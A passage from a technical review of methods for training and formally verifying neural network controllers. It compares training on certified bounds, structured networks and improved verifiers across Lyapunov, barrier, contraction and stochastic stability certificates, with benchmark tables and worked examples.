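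Coverage clearly improved on the robot arm and the race car, but on the other three systems the differences are within the variation between seeds. Clement and colleagues attribute the cart-pole result to the curved edges of the violations, which upright boxes fit badly. Total times fell by factors of 2 to 4.6 on all four systems where both methods finished, but slow runs inflate some of PGD's averages. The times for the robot arm and the unicycle vary so widely that at least one run must have exceeded the stated 150-minute limit, so it isn't clear what that limit covers.

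Clement and colleagues also replaced the map with plain random sampling and kept the rest of the training the same. On the robot arm, random sampling didn't reach a proof within 5,000 rounds, while enumeration needed about 2,100. On the pendulum, they also tried alpha-beta-CROWN in place of the mixed-integer solver. Enumeration then needed 1,704 rounds on average and PGD 1,866, a difference well within the spread. With a value network twice as wide, the averages were 609 and 906.

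Better training states can also make a network easier to verify. The final check became faster on three of the four systems, even though the loss contained no bounds. On the cart-pole it fell from 22 seconds to 5, though the PGD times varied widely. On the robot arm it rose from 47 seconds to 70, but the region was much larger.

The map starts from random states, which will limit it in higher dimensions. If violations fill a millionth of the box, 100,000 random states have a 90% chance of missing all of them. In the eight-dimensional quadrotor problem, CT-BaB's whole certified region fills only about a thousandth of the box, and the last violations inside it would fill far less. PGD can reach such small regions because it follows a gradient. Sampling inside the sublevel set, as Li and colleagues do, would help the map too.

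### Loose bounds or a poor start?

When a verifier can't prove that an attack-trained controller is stable, its bounds may be too loose, but training may also have started badly or missed violations. *Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic*, by Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues, shows how much the start can matter. Its method, like that of Dai and colleagues, uses an exact solver in the training loop, but it first trains the networks on simulated trajectories of up to 15 steps. This early training rewards a steady fall in V and good performance, such as low motor effort, and combines the two scores, each between 0 and 1, by their geometric mean. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 then give 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5, so good performance can't make up for poor stability.

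With this start, training took 1 minute 48 seconds instead of 34 minutes on the pendulum, and 15 seconds instead of 4 minutes on a path-following vehicle. Both versions used the same solver, networks and final condition. Both systems are small, and the controllers have five or seven hidden neurons. But the solver is exact, so loose bounds can't have made it reject a valid controller.

CT-BaB's results on the cart-pole could have a similar cause, since it starts from random weights and its region term conflicts with its bounds while the controller is still poor. Clement and colleagues also show that better coverage alone can enlarge a certified region, which makes it more plausible that some of CT-BaB's advantage on the quadrotor comes from attacking every box.

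Loose bounds are still a problem after training. The two-stage method easily found a large region for the quadrotor, but the verifier couldn't prove convergence in it. Li and colleagues name "more verifier-friendly training strategies" as future work, and training on bounds is an obvious candidate.

One way to combine the approaches is to let the Zubov stage find the box and starting weights, then use CT-BaB instead of the repair stage. This is difficult because the regions are large. CT-BaB ended with 29 million boxes for a quadrotor region of volume 54. At the same density, the two-stage region would need about 3.5 trillion boxes, and a single pass at a million boxes per second would take 41 days. It would be more practical to train on bounds only in an inner sublevel set and enlarge it as far as the computation allows. The boxes that Clement and colleagues draw around violations could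 also be added directly to CT-BaB's dataset, where training would split them further.

The cart-pole would make a good first test. It has only four dimensions, its proof takes 21 hours, and Li and colleagues have published the trained networks. An experimenter could train one of these networks for another hour with a bound term in the loss, train a copy for an hour on attacks alone, and verify both on regions of equal volume. If the first proof took much less time, the difference would be due to the bound term, because both copies would have started from the same network.

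## 2024 to 2026: Training on bounds for barrier, contraction and stochastic certificates

Training on bounds also works for some functions closely related to Lyapunov functions. Barrier functions prove that a machine never enters an unsafe state. Contraction metrics prove that it converges to a planned path, and stochastic certificates prove that it probably reaches its goal despite random disturbances. In each case, a trained function has to satisfy an inequality at every state in a region.

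A Lyapunov function hardly decreases near the equilibrium, so even a slightly loose bound fails there. Barrier, contraction and stochastic conditions can instead hold by a fixed margin everywhere, and then every box passes once it is small enough. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) proves this for its stochastic certificates.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function h is zero or more in the states that count as safe and negative in all forbidden states. Some allowed command must always satisfy

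(rate of change of h) + γ·h ≥ 0

for a fixed positive γ. At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so this command keeps h from falling and the machine stays inside.

Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, run branch-and-bound during training but compute the loss on ordinary sample states, not from the bounds. Every 20 passes through the data, the verifier bounds the barrier condition over boxes and halves those that fail, down to a minimum size. The centres of the boxes that still fail are added to the training data. The method is a form of CEGIS, like many of those described in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025).

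The method reached a proof for a pendulum in 20 minutes with a network of 36 neurons. Wang and colleagues also trained on the same loss with an SMT solver, as Chang and colleagues had done for Lyapunov functions. That version stopped after 89 minutes, at the limit of 100 rounds, without a proof.

The two verifiers took about the same time per round, 16 and 15 seconds. But the solver needed 1.34 seconds to find each counterexample and branch-and-bound needed only 0.004, so the solver found roughly 11 states per round and branch-and-bound roughly 4,000. This fits Dai and colleagues' suspicion that many counterexamples help more than a few of the worst ones. Some of the 4,000 may not be real violations, since a box can fail because its bound is loose.

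Wang and colleagues also trained a barrier function for a robot with four state variables that has to drive around an obstacle. It prevented every collision in simulation, but they report no verification results for it.

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train on the bounds. Their machines have fixed dynamics, so they train only the barrier function B, with the opposite sign convention. B must be positive in unsafe states, at most zero in starting states, and falling wherever it equals zero. To become unsafe, a machine would have to cross B = 0 while B rises, which the last condition rules out.

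The loss adds up three kinds of violation, each measured by a certified bound:

L = max(0, ε − lowest B on unsafe states) + max(0, highest B on starting states) + Σᵢ max(0, highest rate of B on piece i + ε)

When the loss reaches zero, the proof is complete and no separate verifier is needed. The pieces in the last term cover the surface where B = 0. This surface moves as the weights change, so at every step the program splits the state space again and discards the parts where the bounds show that B cannot be zero. The bounds come from zonotopes, which are boxes sheared and projected by a matrix. Like CROWN's lines, they record how each quantity depends on the input.

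Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method on 13 problems with two to nine state variables, using ten random seeds for each. Every run succeeded. FOSSIL, a CEGIS tool, succeeded in 70 to 90% of runs on three of the problems and in all runs on the others. Bound training was faster on nine of the 13. On a linear system with eight variables it took 1 second and FOSSIL took 48 seconds, but on a two-dimensional system with an exponential term it took 19 seconds and FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds.

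The number of dimensions is a poor guide to how hard these problems are. On a four-dimensional linear system, training always succeeded with a purely linear B, but deeper networks succeeded in only 30 to 90% of runs. On the exponential system, no network succeeded when the program split the state space in one round, while two rounds of equally fine splitting raised the best success rate to 90%. As with CT-BaB on the quadrotor, training on bounds depended on having good enough boxes.

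### Certificates for random disturbances

Kong and colleagues study machines subject to continuous random noise, which they model with stochastic differential equations. No controller can guarantee success under such noise, so the proof gives a minimum probability of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe state.

The certificate V is never negative, is at most 1 in the starting states, and is at least β in the unsafe states. Its expected value falls everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe set. Under these conditions, the chance that V ever reaches β is at most 1/β, so the machine reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least 1 − 1/β. A guarantee of 95% requires β = 20.

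The expected rate of change of V is

Σᵢ fᵢ·∂V/∂xᵢ + ½·Σᵢⱼ (g·gᵀ)ᵢⱼ·∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

where f is the closed-loop velocity and the matrix g gives the strength of the noise. The second sum is there because noise raises the average of V wherever V curves upwards. Kong and colleagues write out these derivatives as one large formula and bound it over each box with interval arithmetic. The loss adds up the bounds' violations of all four conditions, so a loss of zero is again a proof.

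During training, the program splits only the boxes with the largest violations. It also merges neighbouring boxes that pass by a wide margin, which CT-BaB never does. Merging boxes that have only just passed changes the loss abruptly and undoes some of the training progress.

The closest earlier method, by Grigory Neustroev and co-authors, trains on samples and then verifies the result on a partition of the state space. Both methods aimed for a probability of 95% with a fixed controller:

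| System | State variables | Time, samples | Boxes, samples | Time, bounds | Boxes, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 129 s | 49,306 | 423 s | 9,227 |
| Linear system | 2 | 54 s | 92,911 | 14 s | 607 |
| Linear system | 3 | out of memory | 434,186 | 11 min | 7,319 |
| Linear system | 4 | – | – | 1.2 h | 61,228 |
| Linear system | 5 | – | – | 31.7 h | 342,208 |

Bound training ended with 5 times fewer boxes on the pendulum and 153 times fewer on the two-dimensional linear system. Merging accounts for some of the reduction, so the counts don't measure how much training tightened the bounds. Bound training still took three times as long on the pendulum, because it has to repeatedly recompute the bounds on its boxes as the weights change.

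The method can also train a controller together with the certificate, which the sample-based method doesn't do. This took 4.8 minutes for a pendulum that has to swing up. For a three-dimensional model of a tilt-rotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight, it took 22.8 hours and used 167,411 boxes.

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues give up the hard guarantee. They train V on samples and then refit only its last layer, which turns the conditions at the sample states into a linear program. With a million samples, this took 94 seconds in ten dimensions. With near certainty, the conditions then fail on at most about 0.013% of states, weighted by how often they are sampled. This does not establish the 1 − 1/β guarantee, which requires the conditions to hold on those states too.

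### Rewriting a condition before bounding it

All these conditions multiply the slope of a trained function by the machine's velocity, and separate bounds on the factors lose the relation between them. Take a single state x with velocity −x and the barrier function h = 1 − x². The slope of h is −2x, so with γ = 1 the barrier condition is

(−2x)·(−x) + 1 − x² ≥ 0

The left side equals 1 + x², which is never below 1. Wang and colleagues' verifier bounds the slope, the velocity and h separately. On the box from −1 to 1, the slope lies between −2 and 2, the velocity between −1 and 1, and h between 0 and 1, so the lower bound on the left side is −2 and the box fails verification.

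*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) reduces this kind of looseness by changing the formula before training. A contraction metric measures distance in a way that can vary from place to place. If the distance between any two nearby trajectories shrinks at a rate c, the effect of the machine's starting state fades. With a suitable tracking controller, the machine can then converge to any path that its physics allows.

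The metric is a matrix M(x) with only positive eigenvalues. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the closed-loop velocity, and let a dot mark the rate of change along a trajectory. Then the matrix

S = M·J + Jᵀ·M + Ṁ + 2c·M

must have no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region. The network outputs a matrix Θ, and M is ΘᵀΘ plus a small constant matrix aI that keeps it positive.

With one state and a = 0, the condition is

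S = 2Θ²·J + 2Θ·Θ̇ + 2c·Θ² ≤ 0

Suppose that in some box Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic then puts S between −5.75 and 1.5, so the box fails. The upper end uses Θ = 1 in the first and last terms but Θ = 0.5 in the middle one, although Θ is the same number in all three. Harapanahalli and colleagues take Θ outside the sum:

S = 2Θ·(Θ̇ + Θ·(J + c))

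Interval arithmetic on this form gives a range from −5 to 0. Both ends are exact, and the box passes.

For matrices, they bound

G = Θᵀ·(Θ̇ + Θ·(J + cI)) + a·(J + cI)

which is not symmetric. Adding G to its own transpose gives S, so the two conditions are equivalent at every single state, but G repeats fewer factors and gets tighter bounds.

The bounds give a range for each entry of G, and the proof needs the largest eigenvalue that G's symmetric part can have within those ranges. Trying every combination of extreme entries would take 2^(n²) matrices for n states, or more than 10³⁰ for ten states. A 1994 theorem by J. Rohn gives the same answer from 2ⁿ matrices, or 1,024 for ten states. The theorem also avoids the looseness of a faster test that replaces the off-diagonal entries with their absolute values. For an n × n matrix in which every entry is −1, the largest eigenvalue is 0, but the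 faster test gives n − 2.

The loss is the largest eigenvalue if that eigenvalue is positive, plus a penalty if M grows too large. The ranges come from CROWN-style linear bounds, so training can reduce the looseness that remains. On a quadrotor with ten state variables, the program trained the controller and the metric together in under 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It started with a region a hundredth of the final size and enlarged it each time the loss reached zero. The final region covers 10 metres to either side in each position and 5 metres per second in each velocity.

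The program needed only 100 boxes because it divided the region along just two of the ten coordinates, roll and pitch. CT-BaB ended with 29 million boxes for its six-dimensional quadrotor, but the two proofs establish different things. The contraction proof applies only while the drone stays inside the region, and it doesn't prove that the drone will stay there. It also sets no limits on the commands.

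Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple way to find starting points from which the drone is sure to stay inside the region. They take a ball around the planned path that fits in the region and shrink it by a factor of about 7. The region is narrowest in roll and pitch, at π/8 radians to either side, so the guarantee covers only starting points within about 0.055 of the path, counting metres, metres per second and radians alike. A finer calculation would allow starting points farther away. In simulation, drones that started all over the region converged to the path, though some left the region on the way. They made no comparison with training on samples.

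The same kind of rewriting helps with the scalar Lyapunov example from the background section. There x⁺ = x − kx and V = x², and interval arithmetic bounded V(x) and V(x⁺) separately. But the drop in V is also

x² − (x − kx)² = kx·(2x − kx)

On a box from l to h, with l > 0, the interval bound on the right-hand side is kl·(2l − kh). The box passes if h/l is at most 2/k, whereas the original form required h/l to be at most 1/(1 − k). For k = 0.1, the limit rises from 1.11 to 20, and the range from 0.5 to 1 needs one box instead of 9. For k = 0.01, the same range needs one box instead of 99.

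Training could not have achieved this, because it can change k but not the formula that the verifier bounds. For a quadratic V = xᵀPx and a step x⁺ = x + Δ, the corresponding form of the drop is −Δᵀ·P·(2x + Δ), which would apply to the quadrotors in the Lyapunov work. The gain there would probably be smaller, because linear bounds already capture much of the cancellation that interval bounds miss.

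Kong and colleagues might also get tighter bounds by rewriting a formula. Their V contains sigmoids σ, and they write the sigmoid's derivative as σ·(1 − σ), the product that Li and colleagues avoided because its bounds were loose. If the stochastic method bounds the product as written, some of its 342,208 boxes are needed only because those bounds are loose.

### Does the certificate's gradient change the controller?

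The Lyapunov literature has no experiment that trains the same controller with and without the gradient of a certified bound. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) ran such an experiment for a different kind of bound in *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning*.

A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² equals x² + (x − y)². To find such a sum, a solver looks for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues such that the polynomial equals mᵀQm, where m lists products of the variables. This is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that solvers handle well. The method covers a whole region at once, without splitting it into boxes, but it works only for polynomials.

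In the pendulum experiment, the solver certifies a margin γ, meaning that V falls at a rate of at least γ throughout the region. A positive margin proves that V decreases everywhere in the region, which is possible only if the region excludes the equilibrium. Training then requires computing how γ changes with the controller.

The solver returns the minimum of c·y over the allowed vectors y, where the controller's weights determine the coefficients c. If c changes slightly, the best y also changes, but that change has no first-order effect on the minimum. The derivative of the minimum with respect to each coefficient is therefore the matching entry of the y the solver has already found. On a small test polynomial, this gave −0.158746 for one coefficient, and estimating the same derivative by re-solving with slightly changed coefficients gave −0.158747.

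Gursoy and Mansard trained controllers for one pendulum and for two coupled pendulums, with five seeds each:

| Training signal | Margin, one pendulum | Runs certified | Training time | Margin, two pendulums | Runs certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the certified margin | 0.0274 | 100% | 53 s | 0.0036 | 100% |
| Violations on a grid of samples | 0.0234 | 100% | 28 s | 0.0024 | 100% |
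| No certificate | −0.80 | 20% | 11 s | 0.0019 | 100% |

Keeping the solver in the loop but blocking its gradient lowered the margin for one pendulum from 0.028 to −0.323, so the gradient does affect what the controller learns. But blocking it leaves training with no signal about stability, so it is fairer to compare the certified gradient with training on the grid of samples. The certified gradient gave a margin 17% larger than sample training for one pendulum and larger by half for two, though all the sample-trained controllers also passed verification.

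The larger margin helped little here because the solver finishes the final proof in a fraction of a second either way. In the scalar system with a weak controller, 17% more slack would reduce the number of branch-and-bound boxes by about 15% with interval bounds or 8% with linear bounds. That alone would hardly justify doubling the training time, although on large systems verification can take far longer than training.

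The extra time may not be necessary. Gursoy and Mansard got the full margin of 0.028 in half the time by starting with ordinary training and using the certificate only in a later phase. Evaluating the certificate at every tenth step was slightly faster still, but it lowered the margin to 0.023, about the same as with samples.

A second experiment, on a design problem outside control, gives a stronger reason to train on certified values. A network had to propose designs whose certified lower bound improved on a standard design by at least 0.005. It trained on problems with 24 and 48 variables, and the test included problems with 160. Networks trained on the certified value met the requirement on all 30 of the largest designs, while those trained on samples failed on 12, all from two of the five seeds. The sample-trained networks had a higher average margin (0.0205 against 0.0114) but a lower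 worst-case margin (−0.0062 against 0.0056). Because a proof has to hold in the worst case, the more consistent results from certified training matter more than the higher average.

### The limit of dimension, and an exception

Most of these methods, like CT-BaB, are limited by how quickly the computation grows with the number of states. Kong and colleagues needed 5.6 times as many boxes and 27 times as much time in five dimensions as in four, even though the system is linear. Harapanahalli and colleagues avoided this growth by dividing only two coordinates, but the number of matrices in their eigenvalue check doubles with every added state, so 20 states would require about a million matrices per box. Sum-of-squares methods don't use boxes, and when each variable interacts with only a few others, their large matrix splits into small blocks. However, the control experiments with them go only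 as far as three pendulums, or six state variables.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) goes much further by considering only monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Traffic is a common example, because more cars on one stretch of road never mean fewer cars later on another. An unsafe state must also stay unsafe when any variable rises, as with a limit on traffic density.

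For such systems, they prove that if a barrier function exists, a monotone one exists, and they use a network that is monotone by design. Over a box, the barrier function's value at the next step is then lowest at the bottom corner and highest at the top corner, so two evaluations give the exact range in any number of dimensions. The check is still somewhat loose because it compares the barrier at the bottom corner with its next value from the top corner, and these are different states.

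The loss uses only these corner values, and a loss of zero is a proof. On a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators, training took 13 minutes and 13,666 samples. The sample count is low because the unsafe set, in which at least one oscillator exceeds a limit, needs only one box per oscillator. On a simpler system with three variables, neither a CEGIS method nor a method based on Lipschitz constants finished within 12 hours.

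A stabilised pendulum is not monotone. To hold the rod upright, the motor has to push back harder than gravity pulls, so a larger angle now means a lower angular velocity at the next step. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their experiments use systems that are already monotone.

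## 2025 to 2026: Tighter bounds from the network's structure or from the verifier

Training on bounds can take hours and can shrink the certified region. Designers can instead get tighter bounds by choosing a network whose structure limits how loose its bounds become, or by training as before and using a better verifier.

### Networks with known derivatives

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami build each hidden layer of V so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs. A factor γ sets the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. In principle, this restriction doesn't limit what can be proved, because multiplying V by a positive constant doesn't affect a stability proof.

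With a smooth activation function such as tanh, the restriction also limits how fast V's slope can change. In the simplest of their designs, the curvature of an L-layer network is at most

0.77·(L − 1)·γ^1.5

where 0.77 is the largest second derivative of tanh. The corresponding limit for an ordinary network grows much faster with depth.

These limits allow the verifier to use Taylor expansions. Suppose it has to show that a function Φ is nonnegative on a box with midpoint m and half-widths v. It computes Φ and its derivatives at m, then subtracts the most that the remaining terms could take away:

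zeroth order: Φ(m) − K·‖v‖

first order: Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)|·v − ½·H·‖v‖²

second order: Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)|·v − ½·vᵀ|∇²Φ(m)|v − ⅙·T·‖v‖²·‖v‖₁

K, H and T are limits on the first, second and third derivatives. All three lines are valid lower bounds, so the verifier uses the highest.

The scalar example shows why the higher orders help. There D(x) = x² − a²x², and the boxes have to cover the range from 0.5 to 1. Suppose we limit the derivatives of x² and a²x² separately and add the limits, as we would have to for a formula too complicated to simplify. On a box from l to h with width w, this gives

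first order: (1 − a²)·l² − w²/2

second order: (1 − a²)·(l² − w²/2)

The first-order bound is twice as loose as the linear bound from the background section, which subtracts w²/4. The second-order bound is nonnegative whenever w is at most 1.41·l, however weak the controller. The derivatives at the midpoint are exact, so x² and a²x² have already cancelled in them. Bisecting until every box passes takes this many boxes:

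| Closed-loop factor a | Interval | Zeroth order | First order | Linear | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 145 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The second-order bound looks better with a quadratic V than with a neural one, because a quadratic's third derivative is zero and the bound's last term vanishes. With a neural V that term remains, but it shrinks with the cube of the box's width.

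Wei and colleagues derive worst-case estimates of the number of boxes, but don't report how many their own proofs needed. For a V with four inputs, one tanh layer and γ = 1, finding the minimum over a box of volume 1 to within 0.001 takes on the order of 16 trillion boxes with zeroth-order bounds and 9 million with first-order ones.

The measured times for proving the decrease condition show a similar gap. The conditions are in continuous time and include a bounded disturbance, such as wind.

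| System | State variables | dReal | Zeroth order only | All three orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | over 1 h in half the runs | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | over 4 h | over 4 h | 13 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | – | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

On the pendulum, alpha-beta-CROWN took 4.4 seconds for a two-layer V and 8.8 seconds for a four-layer one, while the Taylor method took less than a second for both. On the other systems, alpha-beta-CROWN produced invalid numbers or stopped with an error, so only the pendulum allows a comparison of the two methods for this condition.

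Training starts from LQR and minimises violations at sampled states, with a safety margin but no bounds or attacks. All four runs on each system led to a proof. This suggests that a suitable structure can replace training on bounds, at least on small regions. The quadrotor's whole box has a volume of only 1.45, while CT-BaB certified a region of volume 54 for its drone. This comparison is rough because the two drones have different parameters and CT-BaB's proof doesn't cover wind.

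The structure can also shrink the certified region. On the pendulum, the certified region covered 74% of the box with the most flexible kind of Lipschitz layer and about 60% with the other two kinds. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 shortened the robot arm's proof from 9.5 to 5.1 hours, but some of that speedup may not be real, because the verifier works to a fixed tolerance and so checks a flatter V less precisely.

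### Networks that fix the shape of V

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) test two network structures chosen to give V a good shape. Both make V positive away from the equilibrium, so only its decrease has to be proved.

An input-convex network curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, because the weights between its hidden layers can't be negative. A Polyak-Łojasiewicz network has the form

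V(x) = ½·‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

where G is a network that multiplies every distance by a factor between μ and ν. V therefore lies between two quadratic bowls, ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖².

The ratio of ν to μ sets a guaranteed minimum size for the certified region. Suppose the verifier proves that V falls everywhere in a square that extends a distance d to either side of the equilibrium. V is at least ½μ²d² on the edge of the square and at most ½ν²r² at a distance r from the equilibrium. Every state closer to the equilibrium than d·μ/ν therefore has a lower V than any state on the edge, so the certified region contains the disc of that radius.

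For the pendulum, d is 12. With ν = 2μ, the guaranteed disc has an area of 113, and the region that Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified has an area of 262. With ν = 32μ, the guaranteed area falls to 0.4 and the certified area to 64. If ν/μ is too small, however, the network may be unable to represent any valid V.

They trained six kinds of V on the pendulum, with five seeds each, using PGD attacks and a mixed-integer solver in the loop. These are the averages for four of them:

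| Form of V | Certified area | Rounds of training and checking | Time for these rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz | 132 | 1.0 | 57 s |
| Input-convex, with an added L1 term | 50 | 5.4 | 93 s |
| Ordinary network | 40 | 5.4 | 93 s |
| Quadratic | 60 | 1.0 | 11 s |

The quadratic's time includes a warm-up phase that the other times leave out. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz network passed at the first attempt in every run, but its single round took about three times as long as a round for the ordinary network, partly because its squares turn the solver's linear objective into a quadratic one, which slows each check. The structure still saved time because training found a valid V sooner. Yang and colleagues had already made V positive by construction, so doing the same here saves no time compared with their method.

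After the proof, Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify one square ring after another around the training region until a ring fails. On the pendulum, this enlarged the region certified with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network from an area of 132 to 821 on average, without retraining. CT-BaB certified an area of 495 for the same pendulum and torque limit, but only within a box of area 576. On path tracking, the plain quadratic had the largest region after expansion, with an average area of 56 against 24 for the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network.

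### Better cuts inside the verifier

Improvements to the verifier also work on existing networks. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, developed GenBaB, the part of alpha-beta-CROWN that splits on operations such as sines and products as well as ReLUs. GenBaB splits the range of one operation's input, rather than the box of states, and bounds the two cases separately. It chooses the operation by using the linear bounds it already has to estimate how much each split would help.

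For a ReLU the natural cut is at zero, but for a curved function the best place depends on the input range. For tanh on inputs from 0 to 4, the chord lies up to 0.54 below the curve. Cutting at the midpoint, 2, reduces the largest gap to 0.28, while cutting at 1.2 reduces it to 0.12, because the curve bends mostly near zero. GenBaB optimises these cutting points in advance and stores them in a table, so looking one up during verification takes almost no time. Its main application beyond ordinary networks is the control of power flow in electricity grids, and it has no published results on Lyapunov problems.

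*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses linear bounds to shrink boxes before splitting them. A linear bound can be negative at one end of a box and positive at the other. The part where the bound is positive is already proved, so the verifier can clip it off and continue with the smallest box that contains the rest. The same linear bounds can also tighten the ranges of values inside the network.

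In the scalar example with a = 0.9, the linear bound on the box from 0.5 to 1 starts at −0.015 at the left end and rises with a slope of 0.285. It reaches zero at x = 0.553, so D is nonnegative from there to 1. The remaining box, from 0.5 to 0.553, is about a tenth as wide as the original and passes immediately. Bisection would have required bounding two halves instead of this one small box.

In a stability proof, clipping could also remove the part of a box that a linear bound on V shows is outside the sublevel set. This should help most with boxes that cross the boundary of the certified region, which otherwise need many splits.

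Zhou and colleagues report that clipping leaves 96% fewer boxes or subproblems on some benchmarks. A GPU can process the linear constraints in bulk, without a separate solver. Zhou and colleagues don't seem to have tested clipping on Lyapunov functions, but in a comparison with their own verifier, Hyperlyve's developers found that it made alpha-beta-CROWN substantially faster.

### Enumerating the pieces of V

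Hyperlyve avoids bounding the Lyapunov network at all. A ReLU network is linear on each of many flat-sided regions, and every border between regions is a place where some neuron switches on or off. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, list all these regions exactly by stepping across one border after another. Within a region, V's slope is a constant vector c, so the decrease condition in continuous time becomes

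c·F(x) < 0

where F is the closed-loop velocity. Only the physics and the controller remain to be bounded. Hyperlyve does this with linear bounds and branch-and-bound, and uses a small linear program to take the region's slanted sides into account. Positivity needs no bounds either. A linear function is lowest at a corner, so checking V at the corners of each region is enough.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, by contrast, has to bound V's slope and the physics together. Yarbrough and colleagues ran the same finished Lyapunov functions through three verifiers. Vibecheck had come second to alpha-beta-CROWN in the 2026 international verification competition.

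| System | State variables | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 143 s |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 140 s | over 1 h | 3.2 s |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 21.8 s | over 1 h | 3.4 s |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 3.2–3.3 s |

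Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, while the others had a GPU. Its speed-ups on the epidemic model are far larger than any that a training method in this literature has produced on a fixed verifier. But the functions tested all came from a CEGIS loop that used Hyperlyve as its verifier, so they may suit it unusually well. They are also small, with 16 to 48 neurons. The Lorenz function has about 10,900 regions, and the pendulum function has only 37.

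Hyperlyve also returns a counterexample from every region that fails. For an early version of the Lorenz function, all three programs found a violation in about 2 seconds, and Hyperlyve had found 221 after 12 seconds. For a nearly finished robot arm function with one failing region, alpha-beta-CROWN took 53 minutes to find a violation and Hyperlyve took 13 seconds. Attack-based training often ends like this, with few violations left and searches that keep missing them.

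Hyperlyve wouldn't transfer easily to the controllers of Yang and colleagues or CT-BaB. The discrete-time condition compares V at the current and next states, which may lie in different linear regions, so the slope no longer reduces to one constant vector. For the quadrotors, V is quadratic and has no linear regions. Hyperlyve also doesn't train controllers.

Its proofs also cover less than the paper suggests. They show that V decreases throughout a box, but not that trajectories stay inside it. One test system has the velocity −x₁ + x₁x₂ in its first coordinate and a box from −10 to 10 in each direction. At the corner where both coordinates are 10, this velocity is 90, so the state leaves the box immediately. The certified region of attraction is therefore only the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the box.

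### Whether the gains from training carry over

If verifiers keep improving, training on bounds may become unnecessary. In the scalar example, suppose training strengthens the controller from a = 0.99 to a = 0.9. With interval or linear bounds, the verifier then needs fewer boxes, but with second-order bounds it needs only one box for either controller, so the training doesn't help.

Clipping has the opposite effect. It removes nine tenths of the first box for the stronger controller but nothing for the weaker one, whose linear bound is negative throughout that box. Clipping reduces the total number of bounds computed from 7 to 6 for the weaker controller and from 3 to 2 for the stronger one, so the stronger controller's advantage grows from a factor of 2.3 to a factor of 3.

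Training also helps a real controller in ways that may apply to only one kind of bound. Extra slack should help with any verifier, but tightness under one bound is less likely to carry over to another. For example, CROWN could rarely certify the image network trained with IBP.

No published experiment seems to have measured whether a bound-trained controller keeps its advantage under a different verifier. Yarbrough and colleagues came closest by running the same Lyapunov functions through different verifiers. Alpha-beta-CROWN took six times as long on the five-variable epidemic model as on the six-variable one, while Hyperlyve took about the same time on both, so a function that is hard for one verifier can be easy for another. But all the functions came from the same training method, so the results don't show which kind of training transfers best between verifiers. Yang and colleagues also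 ran fixed models through two verifiers, but they didn't compare training methods either.

The missing experiment would compare the quadrotor controllers of Yang and colleagues and CT-BaB using the current alpha-beta-CROWN, with ρ lowered until their regions have equal volumes. Running each proof with clipping on and off, and with and without splits on activations, makes eight runs. At the published speeds, these would take about five hours in total, nearly all of it for the attack-trained controller. If clipping shortened both proofs by the same factor, CT-BaB would keep its advantage. If it helped the attack-trained controller much more, the better verifier would provide part of the benefit of training on bounds.
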